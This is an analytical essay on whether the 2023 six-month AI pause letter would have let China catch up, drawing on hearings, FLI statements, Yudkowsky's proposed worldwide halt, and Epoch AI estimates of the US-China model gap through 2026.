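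Altman argued for something similar at the Senate hearing in May. He proposed requiring developers to have a licence for the most powerful systems (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He said the easiest way to decide which systems to cover would be a compute threshold that could fall as algorithms improved, though he would have preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. He wanted the pressure to fall on the leading companies: "It should be on us. It should be on Google." He expected few companies to be able to train the most advanced models, and saw a benefit in that because the government would have fewer of them to watch. Like a pause, a licensing scheme denies an advantage to any competitor that refuses to cooperate.

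In 2023 this was more a principle than a practical option for the next six months. No American agency licensed training runs, and Altman was asking Congress to create one. Senator Peter Welch, who also wanted an agency, said that Congress could not keep up with technology. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that company scientists would "run circles" around an agency without money and expertise of its own. The executive branch can sometimes move faster. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the Trump administration's June 2026 action against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as an improvised crackdown.

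Domestic law can even reach foreign developers to some extent. Hassabis's proposal would eventually require every frontier model, wherever it was made, to pass tests before being deployed in the American market. A Chinese lab that wanted American customers would have to comply, but one that did without them could train whatever it liked. Altman saw the same limit in 2023, when he told Welch that one danger of a new agency was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Once a government binds the companies under its own law, only their objection about China remains.

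### The compute overhang

Hassabis also thought that a pause "could actually have made things worse", even if everyone had obeyed it. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer in a parents' garage would have "a home computer with the power of a data center". He feared that the world would then depend on "random actors", whereas in 2023 there were "only a few leading actors, and we all know each other".

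The argument from compute overhang is that computing power may keep growing during a pause, while nobody is allowed to use it for larger training runs. Developers normally increase the scale of their runs in steps and can study each model before building the next. When a pause ends, a developer can instead jump straight to the scale it would otherwise have reached gradually, without having seen how the models in between behave.

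If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, a pause of *t* years leaves room for a jump in compute by a factor of *g<sup>t</sup>*. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a six-month pause leaves room for a twofold jump (4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2).

| Length of pause | Jump at fourfold yearly growth | Jump at fivefold yearly growth |
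|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 25 times |
| 10 years | About 1 million times | About 10 million times |

After a six-month pause, the first new run might have used about 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the estimate for GPT-4. The step from the next largest known model to GPT-4 was eightfold, and it came without a pause. Hassabis's example makes the overhang look alarming because it involves a ten-year pause, so it is a good argument against a long moratorium with no plan for ending it, but a weak argument against a six-month one.

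Even the ten-year figures are upper limits, because they assume that hardware keeps improving and spending keeps growing. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for machine-learning chips, it would grow 32-fold in ten years. A run a million times the size of GPT-4's, which cost more than $100 million, would then cost over $3 trillion. Repeating GPT-4's own run would cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could raise but most people working in a garage could not. For a garage programmer to afford it, better algorithms would also have to reduce the necessary compute about a thousandfold. That is possible over ten years, particularly if research continued during the moratorium.

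One reply to Hassabis is that a pause would also slow investment. Companies build huge data centres partly because they expect to train larger models in them, and a ban would make those data centres a less attractive investment. This reply is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Over six months, chips already ordered would keep arriving, and construction under way would mostly continue. Over ten years, investors would have time to put their money elsewhere, but they would not abandon computing altogether, since FLI's pause let companies keep selling their existing models. Many of the chips that serve customers can also train new models once the law allows it.

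Labs could also use the time for safety work. An overhang brings the largest models back to roughly where they would have been without a pause, but does not by itself push them further. If researchers had meanwhile learned to control existing models better, they might be better prepared for the next ones. Altman's account of the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its release suggests that there is useful work to do on a finished model. Hoffman doubted this was the best way to make progress, because he believed that larger models "train to align better with human interests". If he was right, researchers confined to GPT-4 would have lacked the models they could learn most from. A government could in any case reduce the jump after a pause by raising the compute limit in stages instead of lifting it all at once.

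Hassabis's worry about the number of competitors is more convincing for a six-month pause than his worry about the size of the jump. FLI wanted nobody to go beyond GPT-4, but it left every lab behind OpenAI free to catch up. Even if all the labs had complied, OpenAI would have had to stay at that level while Google, Anthropic and others trained models up to it. Several of them might have been level when the pause ended, each with a better chance of winning than before and a stronger reason to hurry.

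## The replies of the letter's authors and of those who wanted more

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first answered the objection in its FAQ of 31 March 2023, in response to a question about whether a pause would let other countries catch up. It replied that the pause concerned only the largest developers, that none of them would "win" by building systems they might be unable to control, and that six months was "not long enough" for others to catch up. Tegmark and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, later added arguments about China's government.

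### Too short to catch up

The argument about time works only against the strong version of the objection, and only if the best developer outside the pause was more than six months behind. FLI did not estimate that lag. Ackman and several other critics had made only the weaker claim that a rival would get closer.

The question in the FAQ was also only about other countries, so the reply offered little to anyone worried about Google or Meta. An American company that ignored the pause might have been much closer to OpenAI than any Chinese developer was.

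Another difficulty is that six months was only a minimum. If the labs had waited for the governance work to finish, the pause might have lasted a year or two, giving a rival more time to catch up. FLI could therefore rely on this argument only if the labs would resume after about six months, whether or not that work was finished.

### What six months was for

A short pause gives up little, but if six months is too short to change the race, critics can ask what it would achieve. Some people who feared AI asked this too. Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, hosted a debate about pausing AI in which every participant thought the technology dangerous and many had signed the letter. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. One reason was that most people expected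 the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 within six months, which fits that expectation.

FLI replied that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to stop and use the time to "coordinate on how they can proceed more safely". This is consistent with the argument about time, because six months might be enough to negotiate an agreement but not to train a rival model. But the value of the pause would then have depended heavily on what the labs agreed. If they had agreed on nothing, they would have gone back to racing with smaller leads and perhaps some extra safety research.

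FLI cited the Asilomar conference, which Pichai had also praised, as a precedent. The conference shows that a pause can lead to rules, though the biologists had much less money at stake than the AI companies did.

Yoshua Bengio raised the question himself in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website. He compared the pause to efforts against climate change, where "every step in the right direction can be helpful". That is a fair reply to people who think a pause would do too little, but it doesn't answer critics who thought a pause was a step in the wrong direction.

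Some participants in West's debate preferred to pause later. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and use their whole lead to work on safety. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. Safety researchers would have more advanced models to study by then, and one leading lab could in theory pause alone.

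Alexander acknowledged the obvious problem that nobody may know when the danger is close or how long the lead is. Tegmark made a similar point in a September 2023 interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), comparing the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in fog so thick that "nobody knows exactly where the edge is". In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the time to brake is before the front wheels are over the edge. These are good reasons to stop early, but they do not show that spring 2023 was the right time.

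### The suicide race

Tegmark (2023) made a more ambitious argument on 25 April 2023 in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. The loudest objection he heard to a pause was "But China!" He doubted that six months would "flip the outcome of the geopolitical race". He also thought that what critics called an arms race, to be won by "us" or "them", was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'". By "it" he meant a superintelligent machine that does not care about people.

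If he was right, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese lab builds such a machine, because neither would control it. To illustrate the difficulty of control, Aguirre later told the podcaster Daniel Filan that ten kindergartners might bring in a chief executive to solve their problems, but they would not be controlling the executive.

Tegmark's claim that nobody can win holds only if the probability of losing control is close to 100%. He cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A 10% risk is alarming, but it leaves a 90% chance that people survive, and in most of those cases it could matter a great deal who was ahead.

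A lower probability can still justify a pause, but the argument is different because it requires comparing the danger of losing control with the danger of China taking the lead. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10%, and it would be ten times as bad as China taking the lead. If a pause raised China's chance of taking the lead by five percentage points, it would need to reduce the chance of losing control by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.0045).

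David Manheim, who took part in West's debate, came away thinking that the vast majority of the two sides' differences were about predictions, not values. Those optimistic about controlling AI opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe. His account probably fits the people in that debate better than American politics, where Schmidt took the dangers seriously and still put China first.

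The calculation also assumes that every developer is equally likely to lose control. If American labs are more careful, an American lead reduces the danger, which is a safety argument for staying ahead. Tegmark's essay offers a partial answer. He thought the race made it hard for even well-meaning company leaders to resist pressure to continue at full speed. If a company has to rush to keep its lead, it has little time to be careful.

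It is also doubtful that the argument applied to the systems FLI wanted to stop. FLI wanted to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and Bengio wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, "which would be technically wrong". He worried mainly about what people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, might do with such tools and their successors. He also feared that AI would concentrate power in a few companies or countries. Both dangers depend on who has the system, so a critic who distrusts Beijing could share all of Bengio's fears and still want America to stay ahead.

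Since the letter, developers have trained many models far more powerful than GPT-4 without humanity losing control of them, so the next step was not the fatal one. FLI could fairly reply that nobody knew in March 2023 which model would be the dangerous one. Still, the suicide-race argument is a stronger case against racing to superintelligence than against training GPT-4's immediate successors.

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) attacks a strategy he attributed to Dario Amodei and RAND, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. He wrote that if America raced China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, "the only winners will be machines". A later post by Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, describes a split among people who worry about AI safety. One camp considers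 superintelligence inevitable, for reasons such as China or capitalism, and wants its own country or company to build it first. The other opposes racing to build it at all.

### China's reasons for restraint

Tegmark questioned whether China would continue, which the replies so far take for granted. Albergotti had asked him how to stop China and Russia from welcoming large computing centres during a Western pause. Tegmark called the problem "overhyped" and said tech lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He said China had cracked down on its own tech companies more than America had, because the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and "is terrified of some Chinese company building a super intelligence".

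Aguirre made a related point to Axios the same month. China required companies to get approval for products such as chatbots, which he took as proof that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to. He acknowledged that the rules also had implications for surveillance.

Tegmark's remark about lobbyists may help explain why the China argument spread, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Rounds and the Pentagon officials who used it were not tech lobbyists. Tegmark's account of the Party's motives is more useful, because on that account China has a reason to restrain its companies even if it does not trust America.

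But approval rules for products do not stop a company from training larger models while it waits, and FLI wanted to pause training. If the Party is terrified of a private company's superintelligence, it might forbid all such work, or it might put the work under state control and continue. Tegmark's account also doesn't imply that Beijing would act in the same six months as Washington.

Tegmark's plan took some account of this. He wanted each government first to gain the power to stop its own companies and researchers from doing something reckless, and only then to negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. Each country would have a domestic reason to take the first step without waiting for the other.

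Critics answer that the country with the stricter rules could lose ground before any negotiation began. The Future of Life Institute seems to have seen the importance of bringing China in early. In the statement it issued as the six months ended, Aguirre called it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and Tegmark asked for a summit with no "second-tier" participants.

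### A promise by everyone

FLI's most direct reply was that it had not asked anyone to stop alone. In the FAQ it supposed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to keep training and deploying larger models, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. Tegmark repeated the point in April, noting that neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to the pause and that "no player can pause alone." He was conceding what Pichai had said on Hard Fork a few weeks earlier, that a unilateral pause would not work.

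A joint pause works only if the labs prefer it to a race and each can believe the others' promises. FLI offered little evidence that they preferred it beyond the companies' public statements about risk. Bengio only suspected that many people in the companies hoped for regulation that "levels the playing field", since the less cautious companies had gained an advantage after ChatGPT appeared.

A year after the letter, Aguirre judged the leading developers much more harshly. He wrote that they had revealed "beyond all doubt" that they were committed above all to speed and "their own competitive advantage". If he was right, FLI's original diagnosis was wrong, and a mutual promise would not have been enough, because the companies wanted to win. But their conduct doesn't show whether he was right, because a lab that dislikes the race but cannot trust its rivals willVkeep training just as a lab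 that enjoys being in front will.

Tegmark's explanation in September 2023 lay between the two. He told Albergotti that "there's a lot of money right off the edge of the cliff", and that many of the companies expected to gain enough power from the technology to stop everyone behind them. On that account, a company can fear the race and still think winning is the safest way to end it.

### From a pause to government standards

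"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Albergotti in the same interview. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked. Elon Musk had already said something similar in June, when he told a conference in France that he had wanted to state his support for a pause "for the record" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). From the start, Bengio had called the hope of persuading the companies "slim".

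These remarks weaken the charge that the letter itself would help China, because a warning that no lab follows gives rivals no extra time. They also make FLI's case harder to assess. In March FLI defended a six-month pause as practical policy, with arguments about who could catch up, but six months later its president described the letter mainly as a way to start a conversation. FLI could sincerely have had both aims, and the letter had asked governments to act if the labs did not. Still, critics did not misread the letter by taking its proposal literally.

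By September FLI was putting most of its effort into government rules. Tegmark wanted an equivalent for AI of the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The riskiest AI projects would then slow down for as long as their developers needed to meet the standard, whether that took two months or two years. Albergotti objected that a system can be tested only after somebody has built it. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, before there is any product to sell. He proposed starting by requiring the few companies that make advanced chips to check who their big buyers were.

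FLI's own recommendations that month included registering large stocks of computing power and requiring a licence to deploy a powerful system. Aguirre complained that companies admitted a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they would slow down. Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'* quotes Tegmark telling the Guardian in October that safety standards could turn a race to the bottom into "a race to the top".

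Government standards apply to a company whether or not it wants to slow down, so Aguirre's later pessimism about the companies' motives does not weaken the case for such standards. Like the licences Altman had proposed, the standards do much less about China.

In an interview published in February 2025, Aguirre told Filan that FLI still wanted AGI development to stop until there was a much better system for managing its risks, and that nobody should build superintelligence without very strong guarantees of safety. Later that year, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. FLI counts more than 134,000 signatures on that statement, over four times as many as on the 2023 letter.

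The newer demand avoids two weaknesses of the old one. It targets systems for which the suicide-race argument is much more plausible, and it has no fixed end, so critics cannot object that it is too short. But because it has no end date, FLI can no longer argue that rivals would not have time to catch up, so the ban has to cover them too.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about advanced AI, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. But he expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought that making such a system safe could take 30 years or more, and that people might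 not survive a failed first attempt to learn from it.

He took the replaceability objection seriously as an account of how AI researchers behave. He wrote that many of them privately expected a catastrophe but believed that others would go on even if they quit, so they thought they "might as well keep going". He called this a collective action problem that the rest of humanity should help the industry solve.

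He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and set a ceiling on training compute, which they would lower as algorithms improved. If America went first, China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate.

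Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky added a note on 31 March denying it and saying that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance willing to attack a non-member would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He argued that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could act even if Russia refused.

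The proposal answers the futility claim because it leaves no country free to take over the work. But it risks war, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether that risk was justified. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Another cited Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site, which, like the 1981 raid, did not lead to war. A third pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so neither strike is much evidence of what would happen if China were bombed.

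Yudkowsky's own example included China in the coalition, with Britain and the United States. If China joined, much of the danger of war would disappear, but so would most of the original objection. His plan covers what a coalition could do about a holdout such as Russia. It depends on China becoming as frightened of AI as he was, and he did not expect governments to adopt it.

Even a halt that every country obeyed would become harder to maintain over time. Alexander pointed out that improving chips and algorithms would eventually let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computing or abandon the halt. Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more people's machines under control. Alexander thought a total stop might delay powerful AI by a few decades.

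## Could China have caught up in six months?

Neither FLI nor critics such as Schmidt and Rounds estimated how far behind China was in March 2023. Later measurements suggest that FLI was right that China could not have caught up in six months that year, but that it would not be safe to make the same claim now.

### Chinese developers in spring 2023

Baidu's Ernie Bot was the best-known Chinese rival to ChatGPT, but hardly anyone could use it. It had disappointed investors in March. On 11 April, Meyer (2023) wrote in *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* that people could try it only by applying to Baidu for a test account. In *Halting AI*, Das (2023) mentioned speculation that Baidu had called off a public showing because the bot was not ready.

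Alibaba and SenseTime also announced chatbot plans in the days before 11 April. Later that year Abiri and Huang (2023), two law professors working in China, also listed models from Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Qihoo 360 in *A Red Flag?*. They thought these companies wanted to overtake their American rivals and had strong government backing. China therefore had plenty of developers willing to carry on during an American pause, but their willingness does not show that any of them could surpass GPT-4.

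The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Das thought this made it "extremely difficult" for Chinese companies to outperform GPT-4. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows how far behind they were. It combines many tests into one score, on a scale where GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score |
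|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 108.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 125.8 |
| Baichuan1-7B | Baichuan | June 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 85.6 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | Early September 2023 | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100.2 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | Late September 2023 | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 111.8 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 117.3 |
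| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 125.5 |

The six-month pause proposed in FLI's letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. The best Chinese model in the table by then was Baichuan2-13B, which scored lower than a model Meta had released before the letter. OpenAI had used about a hundred times as much compute to train GPT-4 as was used to train Baichuan2-13B.

The Chinese models in the table are all publicly downloadable. Ernie Bot or another closed system may have been better than any of them, so the table probably makes China look somewhat weaker than it was. It is also hard to say how much of the gap the export controls caused. They were only five months old when FLI published the letter, and Chinese companies could still use chips they had bought earlier. The controls probably affected what China could do after 2023 more than how far behind it was that spring.

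### Fourteen months to match GPT-4

When critics first replied to the letter, they had few independent comparisons to consult. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of two anonymous models, first ranked GPT-4 in a table covering 24 April to 8 May, with only 13 models and about 13,000 votes, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023).

Epoch AI later used its index to determine that a Chinese model first matched the original GPT-4 in May 2024, a lag of 14 months. Based on the scores, that model appears to have been DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May. It scored a fraction of a point below GPT-4, but Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal.

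A second measure points to the same month. On 14 May 2024, Yi-Large, a closed model from the start-up 01.AI, ranked third in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test from Stanford, behind two newer versions of GPT-4. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the result in *AI expert Kai-Fu Lee's new large model surpasses GPT-4* (2024). Lee, who runs 01.AI, had an obvious interest in announcing that his company had passed GPT-4, but he also told Fortune (2024), "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind."

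The figure of 14 months is approximate. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a likely range of 118.6 to 130.4, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of the model scores four points below the March version, so a tolerance of one point is too fine for the index. The top of Yi-34B's range (122.3) is above the bottom of GPT-4's, so a Chinese model might conceivably have matched GPT-4 in November 2023, but that was still more than seven months after the letter. Qwen-14B came out a few days after the six months ended, and the top of its range is 118.0, just below the bottom of GPT-4's.

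Several other weaknesses affect any such comparison:

- Testers can only score models they have access to, so a closed Chinese model could have matched GPT-4 earlier without appearing in the index.
- Tests in English may undervalue models that developers built mainly for Chinese users. This may not matter much. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE produced scores that correlated very highly with Chatbot Arena's, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*.
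- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring several years of progress with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era.
- Release dates hide work in progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it. If DeepSeek released its model soon after training, the real lag was closer to 20 months.

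The first two could make China's lag look longer than it was, and the last makes it look shorter. None of them comes close to showing that a Chinese developer could have matched GPT-4 by September 2023.

### The arithmetic of catching up

A six-month pause reduces a lag of L months to L − 6 only if the follower keeps up the leader's earlier pace. A more general formula allows for slower and faster followers. Let s be the follower's speed, measured in leader-months per month, so that a follower with s = 0.5 covers half the ground in a month that the leader used to cover. If the leader stands still for P months, the remaining lag is

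L − sP

and a negative answer means that the follower has gone ahead. Three examples show how much depends on the starting point.

| Lag at the start (L) | Follower's speed (s) | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 9 months behind |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 months ahead |

For 2023, L and s don't have to be estimated separately, because a follower takes L ÷ s months to catch up, and Chinese developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4. At the same average speed, they would have closed 6/14 of the gap, or about 43 percent, in six months and needed about eight more months to reach GPT-4. To catch up by the end of the pause, they would have had to progress about 2.3 times as fast.

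This counts heavily against the strong version of the China argument, in which the United States loses its lead. It does not refute the weak version, in which China only narrows the gap, because China would still close 43 percent of it.

The calculation assumes a steady pace, but the best downloadable Chinese model in the table gained about 32 points between June and November 2023 and only about 8 in the six months after that. A follower can apparently narrow a gap quickly when others have already shown how, then take much longer to close the rest.

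### What the formula leaves out

The follower's speed depends partly on the leader. Followers read the leader's papers, build on models that other companies give away, and train on answers from models they pay to use. If the leader stops, some of this help stops too, and s falls.

In 2023 it would probably not have fallen much at first. FLI's pause allowed OpenAI to keep selling GPT-4, so Chinese developers could have continued to learn from its answers. The pause would not have covered Meta's Llama 2-70B either, which was trained with about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's compute. Anyone could download that model from July 2023, and it scored higher than any Chinese model in the table before November. But a follower that draws level with a paused leader has nobody left to copy. The formula is therefore more reliable while a follower is catching up than after it has overtaken the leader, and "3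 months ahead" is best read as an upper limit.

The formula also assumes that the leader makes no progress, although FLI would have allowed research below the threshold. Such research can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. DeepSeek-V2, for example, reached GPT-4's level with about a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI could have spent the six months looking for similar savings and then applied them to a much larger training run. It would have extended its lead in know-how even as rivals narrowed the gap in released models.

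Such savings also mean that a fixed compute threshold would let stronger models through over time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That is less than GPT-4 used, yet Qwen3-Max scores almost 20 points higher.

### Would China have kept going?

So far s has stood for what Chinese developers could do, but it would also have fallen if their government had held them back. On 11 April 2023, two weeks after the letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI that suggested the government might do so. Companies would have to submit their systems for an official security assessment before offering them to the public.

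Shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell that day. Meyer recalled claims that a pause would only benefit China, and pointed out that China was now limiting itself. He doubted that the Chinese threat was "such a solid argument" against other countries pausing.

The final rules took effect on 15 August and were milder than the draft, which had required providers to verify users' real names and had made them more directly responsible for what their models produced. Abiri and Huang nevertheless interpret the final version as a deliberate decision to slow down. Their main evidence is that a company whose model produces forbidden content can be punished even if it took reasonable care, which gives it a strong reason to be cautious. They also cite a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo that stressed the need to avoid the technology's risks. In their view, China had unintentionally given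 the rest of the world a respite in which to think about regulation.

That interpretation is plausible for chatbots but much less so for training, because the rules apply only to services that a company offers to the public in China. The government had also just softened the draft after Chinese scholars, many with links to the industry, objected that it would hinder innovation. Baichuan, Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek all published new models in the three and a half months after the rules took effect. They might have published more without the rules, but they would not have released these models if China had decided to stop.

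Some Chinese experts did want to slow down. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted supporters of the letter in mainland China and Hong Kong. Cai Hengjin, an AI researcher at Wuhan University, thought people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew their expectations. Another signatory, Zhang, hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models, which is close to what FLI wanted. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, was more concerned with giving universities time to adapt their teaching and exams.

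Das suspected that the Chinese supporters wanted a pause because China was behind. A pause would have suited a country that was behind, but he offered no evidence that this was their motive, and the reasons they gave were about safety, jobs and education. Their limited influence is a bigger reason for doubt, because neither a university researcher nor a dean could halt a training run at Baidu. The founder of Qihoo 360, which was developing its own model, dismissed the calls for a pause.

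The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran an anonymous online survey that had received 566 responses from around China by 4 April 2023. Yi Zeng, one of the organisers, had signed FLI's letter.

| Response to the call for a pause | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
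| Support a six-month pause on all research into large models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |

About 18 more people opposed FLI's actual proposal than supported it. Including those who wanted a broader pause gives supporters a narrow lead, at 33.04%. Nearly as many respondents thought a pause would not work, and one reason people gave was that truly stopping was impossible. Some people in China therefore shared the view of Western critics worried about China that a pause would be futile.

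Respondents who worked on large models were less keen on the pause, with 45.71% against it and more than 24% in favor. But 81.43% of them, and 90.81% of all respondents, said every large model used in public services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework.

The respondents chose to take part, and 92% already knew about large models, so they do not represent the Chinese public. The survey does show that informed Chinese opinion was divided in much the same way as Western opinion. It cannot show whether Beijing would have ordered a pause while trying to catch up with the United States, because the anonymous respondents do not set policy and were asked only whether they liked the idea.

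In spring 2023 it was therefore sensible to assume that training in China would continue, and Rounds and Petre were probably right about that. It was a mistake to conclude from this that China could take the lead by the autumn.

### How the gap has narrowed

The same assumption is much more troubling for a pause that starts today. Epoch AI found that, up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. All the models at the frontier had come from the United States. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported that Kai-Fu Lee had already put the gap at five months in October 2024, when a new 01.AI model passed the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena.

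Most estimates for 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair but imperfect substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI.

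The newest estimate is shorter still. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the next release, so a single reading can overstate or understate it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 177 days. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

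The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the result that October in *The Epoch Brief*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months.

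The last column below applies the formula to each estimate, with P = 6 and s = 1.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months | Follower after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average | 1 month behind |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average | 2 months ahead |
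| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | From 2 months ahead to 1 behind |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 | 1.6 months ahead |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | From level to 1 month behind |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 | 3 months ahead |

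Mozilla's figures also allow a guess at s. The length of task that open models can manage has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts s at about 1.4 (5.5 ÷ 3.9). At that rate, a follower 4.4 months behind would finish a six-month pause about four months ahead. Mozilla promotes open-source software, and a ratio between two fitted trends is an unreliable basis for a forecast, but the figures give no reason to assume that s is below one while the leaders are still advancing.

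These numbers overstate the change since 2023, because the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Four months of progress at the new pace equal about seven and a half at the old one. Even so, China is about half as far behind the best models as it was when it took 14 months to match GPT-4.

The United States also has far more computing power than China. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have shown that they can follow the leaders with much less compute. A pause by American labs alone would test whether they could lead with a seventh as much as the United States has, which nobody has yet had the chance to observe.

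### How much China owes to copying

The answer depends heavily on distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's output. Distillation saves money for a lab that is behind and has few chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuse it in training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for its report, which AsiaOne published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*.

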